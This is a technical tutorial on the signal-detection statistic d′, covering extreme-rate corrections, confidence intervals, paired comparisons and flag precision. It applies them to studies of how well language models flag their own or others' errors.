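Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, replaced simulation with direct calculation. If a test has eight signal trials and eight noise trials, there are nine possible numbers of hits and nine possible numbers of false alarms. A computer can list all 81 combinations, calculate d′ and the probability of each, and average the d′ values weighted by those probabilities. The only remaining choice is how to handle combinations for which d′ is infinite or undefined.

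Miller tried three conventions. One replaces a count of 0 with 0.5 and a full count N with N − 0.5, which is the 1/(2N) rule in terms of counts. Another does the same with 0.0001, and the last drops the problem cases. For a true d′ of 2.5 and a threshold at the halfway point, the average estimates were:

| Trials of each kind | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adjust by 0.5** | 2.39 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 2.56 |
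| **Adjust by 0.0001** | 4.58 | 3.45 | 2.76 | 2.57 |
| **Drop the case** | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.57 | 2.56 |

With eight trials of each kind, the convention for handling these extreme cases affects d′ more than most differences between models do, but with 64 it hardly matters. Dropping the extreme cases looks like the least arbitrary choice, but it gives the lowest average d′ in the small tests.

These figures are compatible with Hautus's. Most of the averages in the table are above 2.5, while Hautus found estimates that stayed below the true value, but only with the log-linear rule, which Miller did not test. Both found that the rule they had in common can make the estimate too high or too low.

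The table also shows that the average d′ can change with test size alone, partly because each test has a maximum possible d′. With the 0.5 adjustment, that maximum is 3.1 for eight trials of each kind, 3.7 for 16 and 4.3 for 32. A larger test has a higher maximum, but a score is less likely to reach it, so the average can rise with test size and then fall.

This matters whenever someone compares d′ across tests of unequal size. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments comparing people who had 20 trials of each kind with people who had 80, all with the same true d′ of 2.56. On a standard significance test, the 20-trial group did significantly better in 8.8% of the experiments, rather than the 2.5% expected by chance. The highest possible d′ can also differ within a single experiment. In *Joint attention supports working memory when gaze cues are reliable and task-relevant*, a study of human memory,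 it was about 3.18 for one type of trial and 1.93 for another.

Two language models that take the same benchmark are in this position unless they make the same number of errors. If the benchmark has 100 questions and both models flag every error and no right answer, but one gets eight wrong and the other 32, the 1/(2N) rule gives the first a d′ of 4.08 and the second 4.59. The more accurate model gets the lower value only because it made fewer errors.

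The surest remedy is more data. Miller suggests that 50 to 100 trials of each kind are probably enough if d′ is below 3, and that values near 5 need up to 1,000. For a model that gets 5% of questions wrong, collecting 50 errors takes about 1,000 questions. When that isn't feasible, Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, advise researchers to simulate their own design, because no general rule captures how the distortion depends on the number of trials and the difficulty of the task. They provide an online tool for this.

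### Perfect rates in studies of AI models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 models whether each of 198 portraits was a real photograph or AI-generated. The models were not checking their own answers, so the results don't measure error flagging, but d′ is calculated the same way, with an AI-generated image as the signal. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI-generated images but also labelled 15 of the 66 real photographs as AI-generated.

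One model flagged every error, so its hit rate was 1. When that rate was "clamped", meaning replaced by a number just below 1, the model's d′ was 5.50. The log-linear correction gave 3.41. The 5.50 matches a replacement value of 0.999999, and a value of 0.9999 would have given 4.47 from the same 198 verdicts. Kim and colleagues treat the 5.50 as an artefact and report 3.41. For models whose rates were well away from 0 and 1, the correction changed d′ by at most 0.07.

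The same study includes a run with no false alarms. In its ordinary run, GPT-5.6 Sol called one of the 66 real photographs AI and had a log-linear corrected d′ of 3.13. At maximum reasoning effort, it called none of them AI and caught 117 AI images instead of 115. Its uncorrected d′ rose from 3.30 to infinity, and its corrected d′ rose to 3.63. The one photograph accounts for 0.43 of that 0.50 increase, so a single verdict can change even a corrected d′ substantially when a rate is near 0 or 1.

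Extreme rates also change what a comparison between models measures. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six models could distinguish words they had generated from words a user had supplied. In the first experiment, every model recognised all of its own words, which were still in the conversation. If we count those as hits, every model has the same hit rate, and the correction assigns them all the same finite z. Any difference in d′ between them must then come from how often they labelled the user's words as their own.

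### What to report

A report should give the four counts first so that readers can apply any rule themselves. For example, "It flagged 5 of 5 wrong answers and 5 of 45 right ones" shows that H is based on only five answers. The report should then name the rule used to calculate d′ and say whether it was applied to every table or only to those with an extreme rate.

It should also give the result under a second rule that could disagree with the first. The log-linear and 1/(2N) rules gave similar values for the 50-answer table, 2.56 and 2.50, but both use the same half-count. Adding 0.25 instead gave 2.89. If a model's rank depends on that choice, the test had too few errors to settle the ranking. Even when the rules agree, chance variation in five answers still makes the estimate imprecise, and a confidence interval has to account for it.

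## How is a confidence interval for d′ obtained when there are few wrong answers?

If a model took a second test with new questions of the same kind, it would make different errors and flag a different share of them, so its d′ would change. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many such tests, includes the model's long-run d′ 95% of the time. When the model makes only a few errors, the interval is wide and depends on the method used to calculate it.

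### The standard formula

Gourevitch and Galanter published the usual approximation in 1967:

**variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H)/[N_wrong × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F)/[N_right × φ(z(F))²]**

N_wrong and N_right are the numbers of wrong and right answers, and φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% interval is d′ ± 1.96 standard errors.

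Both terms are derived the same way. A rate p measured on N independent answers has variance p(1 − p)/N. A small change in p changes z(p) by 1/φ(z(p)) times as much, so the variance of z(p) is the variance of p times the square of that factor. The two variances add because H and F are measured on different answers.

In the 60-answer example, the model flagged 9 of 15 wrong answers and 5 of 45 right ones, and d′ was 1.47. The calculation is:

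- Wrong answers: 0.60 × 0.40 / (15 × 0.386²) = 0.107
- Right answers: 0.111 × 0.889 / (45 × 0.189²) = 0.061
- Standard error: √(0.107 + 0.061) = 0.41
- 95% interval: 1.47 ± 0.80, or 0.67 to 2.28

Under the two-curve model, the ends of the interval correspond to AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.95. We can therefore tell that the flags carry some information, but not whether they are mediocre or excellent.

The 15 wrong answers account for 64% of the variance. Doubling the number of right answers by adding 45 would reduce the standard error from 0.41 to 0.37, while doubling the number of wrong answers by adding 15 would reduce it to 0.34. With unlimited right answers but the same 15 wrong ones, the standard error would be 0.33.

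The larger class can contribute more to the variance when its flag rate is near 0 or 1, because z is harder to estimate there. The quantity p(1 − p)/φ(z(p))² is 1.6 when p is 50%, 2.9 when it is 10% and 13.9 when it is 1%. If a model flags one right answer in 100, those 100 answers contribute 13.9/100 = 0.139 to the variance, more than the 15 wrong answers do in the example. Evaluators should therefore check both terms when a model rarely flags answers.

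### How many questions a test needs

For an accurate model, the precision of d′ depends mostly on the number of wrong answers. The table below applies the standard formula to a model that gets 93% of its questions right, with the same H and F as in the 60-answer example.

| Wrong answers | Questions needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 229 | d′ ± 0.66 |
| 32 | 457 | d′ ± 0.47 |
| 64 | 914 | d′ ± 0.33 |
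| 128 | 1,829 | d′ ± 0.23 |
| 256 | 3,657 | d′ ± 0.17 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions. Harder questions would produce wrong answers faster, but d′ may differ on them.

Comparing two models takes many more questions. Suppose both have this accuracy and about these flag rates, and each takes a separate test with 64 errors. The standard error of the difference in d′ is then 0.24. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.67. To detect a difference of 0.2 with the same probability, each model would have to make about 710 errors, which takes roughly 10,000 questions.

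### How accurate the standard interval is

Jeff Miller checked the standard interval with the same enumeration of possible hits and false alarms that he used to compute exact averages for d′. The 60-answer example has 736 combinations (16 × 46), whose probabilities depend on the true d′ and the threshold.

A computer finds the ends of the interval by trying one true d′ after another. The upper end is the true d′ at which a test would give a d′ as low as the observed one only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the true d′ at which a test would give a d′ as high as the observed one only 2.5% of the time. The evaluator has to choose a rule for rates of 0 and 1, and a threshold for each candidate d′. Jeff Miller placed the threshold halfway between the two curves, but for a model that seldom flags, it makes more sense to hold c at its observed value.

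The standard upper limits turned out to be close to the exact ones, here calculated with the half-count adjustment for extreme rates:

| Observed d′ | Answers of each kind | Exact upper limit | Standard upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.89 | 2.86 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 2.5 | 16 | 3.60 | 3.67 |
| 3.0 | 16 | 4.12 | 4.34 |
| 3.0 | 128 | 3.45 | 3.47 |

Jeff Miller concluded that the standard interval is quite accurate when d′ is at most 2.5 and there are more than 50 to 100 trials of each kind. His results compare the ends of intervals and don't give *coverage*, the percentage of intervals that contain the true value. They also assume equal numbers of signal and noise trials, but an accurate model gives more right answers than wrong ones, so it is safest to apply the minimum of 50 to 100 to the wrong answers alone.

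Another weakness of the formula is that it requires the true H and F, and an evaluator has only the observed ones. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, tested the formula with the observed rates instead. They simulated 72 combinations of true d′, threshold and test size, with 20 to 80 trials of each kind, and ran each combination 100,000 times. They adjusted extreme rates by half a count.

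The standard formula did worst when true d′ was 3, there were 30 trials of each kind and the threshold was half a standard deviation from the halfway point. It overestimated the variance by about 140% on average, which makes the standard error about 55% too large. In these conditions, one of the two rates is very close to 0 or 1, where the formula is most sensitive. The average error of exact enumeration, which also used the observed rates, never exceeded 18%. For a true d′ of 1 or less, the standard formula did about as well as enumeration.

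Suero and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the variance by enumeration, and they provide R code for it. They studied the variance of d′ rather than how often intervals contain the true value, but their results suggest that the standard interval is often too wide when d′ is high and the test is small.

### Resampling the answers

The *bootstrap* uses the test in place of the supply of possible questions. In the 60-answer example, the evaluator draws 15 answers at random from the 15 wrong ones, putting each back before drawing the next, then draws 45 from the 45 right ones in the same way. Some answers appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator calculates d′ for the new set, repeats the process 10,000 times, and sorts the results. The 250th and 9,750th values are the ends of the 95% interval.

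Another option is to draw 60 whole questions without separating right from wrong. The number of errors then varies from one draw to the next, as it would in a new test. If a test has only five errors in 50 questions, about one draw in 200 contains no errors, which leaves H undefined. Drawing within each class avoids this, but it treats the number of errors as fixed.

In either case, some draws have a rate of 0 or 1, so the evaluator has to apply a correction to each draw. Kim and colleagues used 10,000 draws with the log-linear correction in their portrait study. They note that the ends of their intervals could move by about 0.05 depending on the random draws and the method for picking percentiles. The second decimal place of a bootstrap interval is therefore not very meaningful.

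With plenty of data, the bootstrap and the standard formula give nearly the same confidence interval. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), people worked in online groups and then judged whether each teammate was a human or an AI. They made 685 judgments of AIs and 887 of humans. Their d′ was 0.117, with a bootstrap interval from −0.007 to 0.257. The standard formula gives −0.01 to 0.25 from the same counts.

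The bootstrap fails when a model flags all of its wrong answers. If there are five and all five carry a flag, every draw from them also has five flags out of five. The hit rate never varies, so the interval includes no uncertainty about it. Correcting the hit rate doesn't help, because every draw's rate changes to the same number. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* provides a bias-corrected bootstrap in R, but it has the same problem, because no adjustment can recover variation that is absent from the draws.

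### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for H and F before the test, and updates it with the counts. The simplest prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the 60-answer test, H then follows a Beta(10, 7) distribution and F follows a Beta(6, 41) distribution. The two numbers in each distribution are the counts of flagged and unflagged answers, each plus 1.

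To get the interval, a computer draws 10,000 values of H and 10,000 of F from these distributions, calculates z(H) − z(F) for each pair, sorts the results, and takes the 250th and 9,750th as the endpoints. The interval is about 0.64 to 2.18. No correction is needed because a Beta distribution never produces a rate of exactly 0 or 1.

However, the prior favors values of d′ near 0. If H and F are each equally likely to take any value, then z(H) and z(F) each follow a standard normal distribution, so their difference, d′, is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √2. Before we see any data, d′ therefore has a 95% chance of lying between −2.77 and 2.77. The prior hardly matters with hundreds of errors, but with five it pulls the interval noticeably toward 0.

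### Profile likelihood

The two-curve model is equivalent to a *probit regression*, a standard way to model a yes/no outcome:

z(probability of a flag) = −t + d′ × W

Here t is the flagging threshold, and W is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Fitting this regression to the answers in any statistics program gives d′ as the coefficient of W.

The program will usually also print a standard error, but this estimate is unreliable in small tests. Suero and colleagues found that variances from maximum likelihood, the method used to fit such models, were nearly identical to those from the standard formula and had the same large errors.

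To compute a *profile likelihood* interval, the program takes each candidate d′ and finds the threshold that makes the observed flags most probable. The interval includes the candidate if the logarithm of that probability is within 1.92 of the highest value for any d′. The interval can therefore extend further on one side of the estimate than on the other. For the 60-answer example, it runs from 0.68 to 2.30.

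### Five errors, all flagged

The methods agree well for the 60-answer example, but not for the earlier 50-answer example, in which the model flagged all five of its wrong answers and 5 of its 45 right ones:

| Method | 9 of 15 wrong answers flagged | 5 of 5 wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 0.67 to 2.28 | 0.91 to 4.21* |
| Bootstrap within each class | 0.67 to 2.30* | 2.20 to 3.23* |
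| Bayesian, uniform priors | 0.64 to 2.18 | 1.18 to 3.88 |
| Profile likelihood | 0.68 to 2.30 | 1.62 to infinity |

(In both columns, the model flagged 5 of 45 right answers. An asterisk marks intervals calculated with the log-linear correction.)

The bootstrap interval in the last column is the narrowest only because it leaves out the uncertainty about H, which is large. A model that flags 48% of its errors in the long run has a 2.5% chance of flagging five out of five. With a false-alarm rate of 11%, a hit rate of 48% corresponds to a d′ of only 1.17.

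The profile likelihood interval has no upper end because the data are consistent with a model that flags every error it makes. The other methods give an upper end, but its value depends largely on the correction or the prior. The lower end is more informative, since every method puts it well above 0. It still varies from 0.91 to 1.62 across methods, excluding the bootstrap, so five errors are enough to show that the flags separate wrong answers from right ones better than chance, but too few to show how much better.

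### What simulations of language-model tests show

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and measured how often confidence intervals contained the true value (their coverage). The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies intervals of the form "estimate ± 1.96 standard errors" when there is a lot of data. For plain accuracy on 100 questions, these intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. Bootstrap intervals also fell short, especially on smaller benchmarks, while Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage.

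Bowyer and colleagues' most relevant result concerns the F₁ score, which combines the hit rate with precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) and, like d′, is a non-linear function of the four counts. Bootstrap intervals and intervals based on the same kind of approximation as the Gourevitch and Galanter formula both contained the true F₁ too rarely, while Bayesian intervals again did well. The Bayesian intervals used a joint uniform prior on the four cells of the table, which for d′ gives the same answer as separate uniform priors on H and F.

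This is good evidence for Bayesian intervals, but it doesn't prove that they are best for d′, which the study didn't include. The main simulations also gave the Bayesian method an advantage, because the true rates came from the uniform distribution it used as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still had coverage at least as good as the CLT intervals did.

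Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, instead recommends standard errors based on the CLT and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated. The disagreement is partly about test size, since his argument assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the CLT for benchmarks with thousands. But H depends only on the wrong answers, so even a large benchmark can have too few of them to rely on the CLT for d′.

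### Several answers to one question

All of the intervals so far assume that the answers are independent. Asking each question several times to collect more wrong answers can violate this assumption, because repeated answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together and to carry the same flag.

If the evaluator in the 60-answer example asks every question ten times and the model repeats itself exactly, there will be 150 wrong answers and 450 right ones. The standard formula then gives a standard error of 0.13 instead of 0.41. The repeats add no information, so the correct standard error is still 0.41.

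The remedy is to resample questions instead of answers. The evaluator draws 60 questions with replacement, keeping all ten answers and their flags for each one. A question that the model answered correctly six times and incorrectly four times adds six answers to one row of the table and four to the other. The evaluator then tallies the four counts, calculates d′, and repeats the process. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same when a test contains several paraphrases of each question.

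The size of the problem depends on how similar the grouped answers are. Evan Miller compared ordinary standard errors for accuracy with ones adjusted for groups of related questions. The adjusted standard error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in ten languages, and only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, cites the threefold figure for repeated answers to one question, but Miller's figure comes from different questions about the same passage.

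Underestimates of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the correct values 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the published ones.

Asking each question more than once is still useful if the model's answers vary, because it averages out the randomness in the answers. It doesn't reduce the variation that comes from which questions happen to be on the test. In an example by Evan Miller with questions of widely varying difficulty, asking each one four times halves the variance of the accuracy score, and no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds.

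Botella and Suero (2019), in *Recovering the variance of d' from hit and false alarm statistics*, warn that neither the standard formula nor exact enumeration is appropriate for a group of people who differ in discriminability or threshold. The same reasoning applies to a model under different prompts. Suppose its hit rate averages 60% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each prompt yields 50 wrong answers. The binomial variance of one prompt's hit rate is 0.0048, but including the differences between prompts raises it to 0.0146, about three times as large. An interval calculated from a single prompt therefore applies only to that prompt.

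### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, some of the luck affects both of them. A set of unusually easy questions raises both accuracy scores, for example, and largely cancels out of the difference. If the two scores have a standard error of SE_A and SE_B and a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is:

**√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)**

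With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing the results in this way halves the variance of the difference.

Pairing is simplest when the same items count as errors for every model. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems, some of which described physically impossible designs, such as a disk spinning faster than its burst speed. Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 impossible disks under the ordinary prompt and all 18 under a prompt that heavily penalized wrong answers.

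Because the same 18 disks were impossible under both prompts, Yang and Wang could use an *exact McNemar test*, which uses only the items whose outcome changed. All nine changes went in the same direction, which would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. But this was one of 40 such tests, and adjusting for that number raised the P value to 0.14, so even a rise from 50% to 100% was not significant.

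Error flags are harder to compare between models because each model makes its own mistakes. If model A gets a question wrong and model B gets it right, the question counts toward A's hit rate and B's false-alarm rate. The two hit rates therefore cover different sets of questions, so a McNemar test on the hits isn't possible. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) has a similar complication because it scores each model only on questions that model first answered correctly. It resamples questions, keeping all the models' outputs for each question together.

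The same procedure works for d′:

1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, with replacement.
2. For each question drawn, keep both models' answers and flags.
3. Build a separate table of four counts for each model and calculate both values of d′.
4. Record the difference, repeat 10,000 times, and take the 250th and 9,750th values in order.

Pairing helps less for d′ than for accuracy. Suppose each model makes 70 errors, but only 30 are on the same questions, and the models' flags on those 30 have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation between the two hit rates is then only 0.5 × 30/70 = 0.21. Pairing can even widen the interval, because when both models flag a question that A gets wrong and B gets right, A's d′ rises and B's falls. The bootstrap accounts for both effects automatically, but it still fails if either model flags all or none of its errors.

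Using only the questions that both models got wrong would avoid the problem, but those questions are probably harder than average, and the result would no longer measure how well each model flags its own errors.

### Overlapping intervals

Two models' d′ values can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose model A has a d′ of 1.0 and model B has 1.7, each with a standard error of 0.2, from separate tests. Their intervals are 0.61 to 1.39 and 1.31 to 2.09, which overlap. But the standard error of the difference is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, so the interval for the difference is 0.15 to 1.25, which excludes 0. This happens because the standard error of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two separate standard errors.

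When the interval for the difference between two d′ values includes 0, the true values may still differ. In the trivia test by Park and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a d′ of 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash had 0.68. If each had reached its value on a separate set of 1,000 questions, the standard formula would give an interval of about −0.24 to 0.78 for the difference. That interval is compatible with no difference, but also with a large advantage for Claude. If the rates stayed the same, each model would need about 3,600 questions for the interval to exclude 0.

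To show that two models are about equally good, an evaluator has to decide in advance the largest difference in d′ that wouldn't matter, and then check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses bounds fixed in advance. If the margin is 0.3 in either direction, two separate tests with 64 errors each would be too small under the rates in the planning table. The interval would extend 0.47 on each side of the estimate, so it couldn't fit within the margin even if both models had the same d′.

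## How should precision among flagged answers be read?

Precision among flagged answers is the probability that a flagged answer is wrong. Users want to know this when they see a flag, and neither H nor d′ gives it. In the 60-answer example, the model flagged 14 answers and 9 of them were wrong, so precision was 9/14, or 64%. That figure holds only for that test's error rate and flagging threshold, and either can change while d′ stays the same.

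### The formula

Let π be the error rate, and take N answers. The model flags a share H of the πN wrong answers, which gives πHN hits, and a share F of the (1 − π)N right ones, which gives (1 − π)FN false alarms. Precision is the number of hits divided by the number of flags, and N cancels:

**precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]**

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the number of wrong answers for each right one. Dividing hits by false alarms gives:

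**odds of error given a flag = π/(1 − π) × H/F**

The first factor is the *prior odds*, the odds of error before anyone looks at the flags. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, H/F, which is how many times more often the model flags a wrong answer than a right one. In the example, the prior odds are 15/45 = 1/3 and the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.111 = 5.4. Their product is 1.8, or nine wrong answers for every five right ones among those flagged, which again gives a precision of 64%.

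### Precision falls when errors are rare

If H and F stay as they are in the example, 1,000 answers would give these results at three error rates:

| Error rate | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 150 | 83 | 64% |
| 5% | 30 | 106 | 22% |
| 1% | 6 | 110 | 5% |

False alarms change little, but hits drop from 150 to 6 because there are fewer errors to find. Precision on a benchmark full of hard questions is therefore a poor guide to precision on easy ones, even if the flags separate wrong answers from right ones equally well on both.

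Precision means little until we compare it with the error rate, π. A model that flags answers at random has equal H and F, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its precision equals π. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models look for mistakes in 237 physics solutions written by language models, of which 107 (45%) contained an error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 94.5% of the solutions, and its published rates imply a precision of about 46%, one percentage point better than random flagging. Claude Fable 5 flagged 35% of them, with a precision of about 94%.

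In the table above, a precision of 5% at an error rate of 1% is about five times what random flagging would achieve. This multiple, precision divided by the error rate π, is the *lift*. Lift can't exceed 1/π, so even perfect flags have a lift of only 4 when a quarter of answers are wrong. H/F has no such ceiling, so it is better for comparing flags across tests with different error rates.

### Precision rises with the threshold

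Raising the flagging threshold lowers both H and F, but in the two-curve model F falls by a larger factor. H/F therefore rises, and precision with it, while the model catches fewer errors. The table below keeps d′ at 1.47, its value in the 60-answer example, and varies the threshold:

| F | H | Precision if 25% are wrong | Precision if 5% are wrong | Precision if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
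| 0.01 | 0.20 | 87% | 51% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 74% | 31% | 8% |
| 0.11 | 0.60 | 64% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.23 | 0.77 | 53% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.50 | 0.93 | 38% | 9% | 2% |

The same d′ can give a precision of 2% or 87%. The first row is the least certain, because an F of 0.01 depends on the far tail of the right-answer curve, where a departure from the normal shape matters most.

Real checkers differ in their thresholds just as much. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested models that look for invented or inaccurate references in academic papers. They considered an error rate of about 2% realistic for papers submitted to a conference. The d′ and precision values below follow from their published hit and false-alarm rates:

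| Checker | H | F | d′ | Precision if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 1.58 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 2.34 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.500 | 0.100 | 1.28 | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 1.21 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 0.967 | 0.478 | 1.89 | 4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 have almost the same d′, but Gemini's flags are right more than twice as often because its threshold is higher. Database lookups raised GPT-5.1's d′ from 1.21 to 1.89 and the share of bad references it caught from 84% to 97%. Its precision didn't improve because H and F rose in nearly the same proportion.

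Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision, though Claude Opus 4.7 separates bad references from good ones much better. If Claude's threshold were raised until it flagged only 5% of the good references, as Gemini does, the two-curve model predicts that it would still catch 76% of the bad ones and have a precision of 24%.

The error rate doesn't affect how these checkers rank by precision, because they all have the same prior odds on the same set of references. This assumes that H and F stay fixed, which they may not. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers published after its training data ended. At that rate, even a checker that caught every bad reference would have a precision of 2.6%, barely above the 2% that random flagging achieves.

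### Errors among unflagged answers

Precision describes only the answers with a flag. A user who trusts the rest also needs to know how many of those are wrong. The odds formula works here too, with the shares of unflagged answers in place of H and F:

**odds of error without a flag = π/(1 − π) × (1 − H)/(1 − F)**

In the 60-answer example, the odds that an unflagged answer is wrong are 1/3 × 0.40/0.889 = 0.15, roughly half the odds for all answers. Of the 46 unflagged answers, 6 (13%) are wrong, compared with 25% of all answers.

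With the same H and F, 2.3% of unflagged answers would be wrong at an error rate of 5%, and 0.5% at an error rate of 1%. In the second case, 99.5% of unflagged answers would be right, which is only slightly higher than the 99% of all answers that are right. Like precision, this figure has to be read alongside the overall error rate.

### Three models compared

The trivia test by Park and colleagues, in which a "No" to whether the model knew the answer served as the flag, shows how the error rate and the threshold combine. GPT 5.2's flags were right 46% of the time, compared with 23% for Gemini 3 Flash and 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

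| | Error rate | Share flagged | H/F | Precision | Errors among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 14.76% | 7.41% | 4.9 | 46% | 12.25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.32% | 3.66% | 3.8 | 23% | 6.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.81% | 17.80% | 3.0 | 18% | 4.35% |

GPT 5.2 and Claude have nearly the same d′ (0.94 and 0.95), so almost none of the gap in precision between 46% and 18% comes from a difference in how well they separate wrong answers from right ones. GPT 5.2 made more than twice as many errors, so its prior odds of an error were 2.4 times Claude's. It also had a higher threshold for flagging, which raised its H/F to 1.6 times Claude's.

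We can separate the two effects by changing one thing at a time. If GPT 5.2 had flagged right answers as often as Claude did, its predicted precision would fall from 46% to 34%. With Claude's error rate as well, it would fall to 18%, the same as Claude's precision.

Gemini and Claude had similar error rates. Gemini's precision was higher despite its lower d′ (0.68) because it had a stricter threshold for flagging answers. If Gemini had flagged right answers as often as Claude did, its predicted precision would be 16%, slightly below Claude's.

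Claude does best in the last column, although it has the lowest precision. The error rate among its unflagged answers was 36% lower than its overall error rate, while the reduction was 17% for GPT 5.2 and 8% for Gemini. But a user of Claude would have to check 18% of the answers, compared with 7% for GPT 5.2 and 4% for Gemini.

### How uncertain precision is

Precision is a proportion, so an evaluator can calculate an interval for it directly. The *Wilson interval* is a standard choice that works reasonably well for small samples. For a proportion p out of n answers, with k = 1.96, it is:

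[p + k²/(2n) ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/(4n²))] / (1 + k²/n)

Of the 14 flagged answers, 9 were wrong, and the interval for that proportion runs from 39% to 84%. Of the 46 unflagged answers, 6 were wrong, and the interval runs from 6% to 26%.

These intervals apply only at the test's own error rate. To estimate precision at another error rate, the evaluator needs an interval for H/F. The logarithm of H/F has an approximate standard error of:

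√[(1 − H)/(N_wrong × H) + (1 − F)/(N_right × F)]

In the example this is √(0.40/9 + 0.889/5) = 0.47. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors on the logarithmic scale means multiplying and dividing H/F by 2.5, which gives a range of 2.1 to 13.6. If 5% of answers were wrong, the estimated precision would be 22%, with an interval of about 10% to 42%. Because the model flagged only five right answers, most of the uncertainty here comes from F, unlike in the interval for d′.

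The approximation fails when there are no false alarms, because it divides by zero. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) uses a more conservative method that still works in that case. It computes separate exact 95% intervals for H and F. The lower bound on precision combines the lower end for H with the upper end for F, and the upper bound does the reverse. The lower bound can be too high only if the true H is below its interval or the true F is above its interval. Each has a probability of at most 2.5%, so the bound holds at least 95% of the time. The same argument applies to the upper bound, but the guarantee that both bounds hold at once is only 90%.

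In the 60-answer example, the exact intervals are 0.32 to 0.84 for H and 0.04 to 0.24 for F. At an error rate of 5%, these bounds would put precision between 7% and 54%.

### Checking calculations in medical physics

Nusrat developed these bounds for a test of whether models can catch mistakes in medical physics, such as a wrong radiation dose. Twelve models checked a colleague's calculations, seeing either the full worksheet or only the final result. In each format, most models checked 150 correct calculations and 150 with one planted error, and the two most expensive models checked 75 of each.

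Claude Sonnet 5.5, checking results alone, flagged 148 of the 150 wrong calculations and 16 of the 150 correct ones. Its d′ was about 3.5, and 90% of its flags were right. But half of the calculations in the test were wrong, and errors are rare in a clinic. If 1% of calculations were wrong and H and F stayed the same, only 9% of its flags would be right.

That was the best any of the seven weaker checkers did when they saw only the result. For all seven, the upper bound on precision was at most 14%. For the five strongest checkers, estimated precision ranged from 20% to 100%, but the lower bounds were only 10% to 28%.

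The 100% estimates come from models that raised no false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, flagged 145 of the 150 wrong results and none of the 150 correct ones. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%, which would lower precision to 28% if 99 of every 100 calculations were correct. Raising this lower bound on precision to 50% would take about 400 correct calculations with no false alarms. Measuring precision when errors are rare therefore requires many right answers, even if the test already has enough wrong ones to estimate H well.

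The two formats also show how the threshold for flagging affects precision. When gpt-oss-120b saw only the result, it flagged 97% of the wrong calculations and 25% of the correct ones. With the worksheet, it flagged 83% and 5%. Its d′ was about the same in both cases (2.5 and 2.6), but if 1% of the calculations were wrong, its precision would be 4% with the result alone and 15% with the worksheet.

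All these projections assume that H and F would be the same in a clinic as in the test. H may be lower in a clinic, since 85% of the planted errors changed the final result by at least 5%, and smaller errors are harder to notice.

The test also measures how well models check a colleague's work, not their own. In a follow-up, Nusrat gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a set of 20 treatment calculations that require a correction for distance. The model left out the correction in all 20 of its own attempts. When it checked a colleague's results, it accepted all 20 that had the same omission and flagged 19 of the 20 correct ones. A model that checks its own work always shares the author's misconceptions, so it can fail to flag the errors it makes most often.

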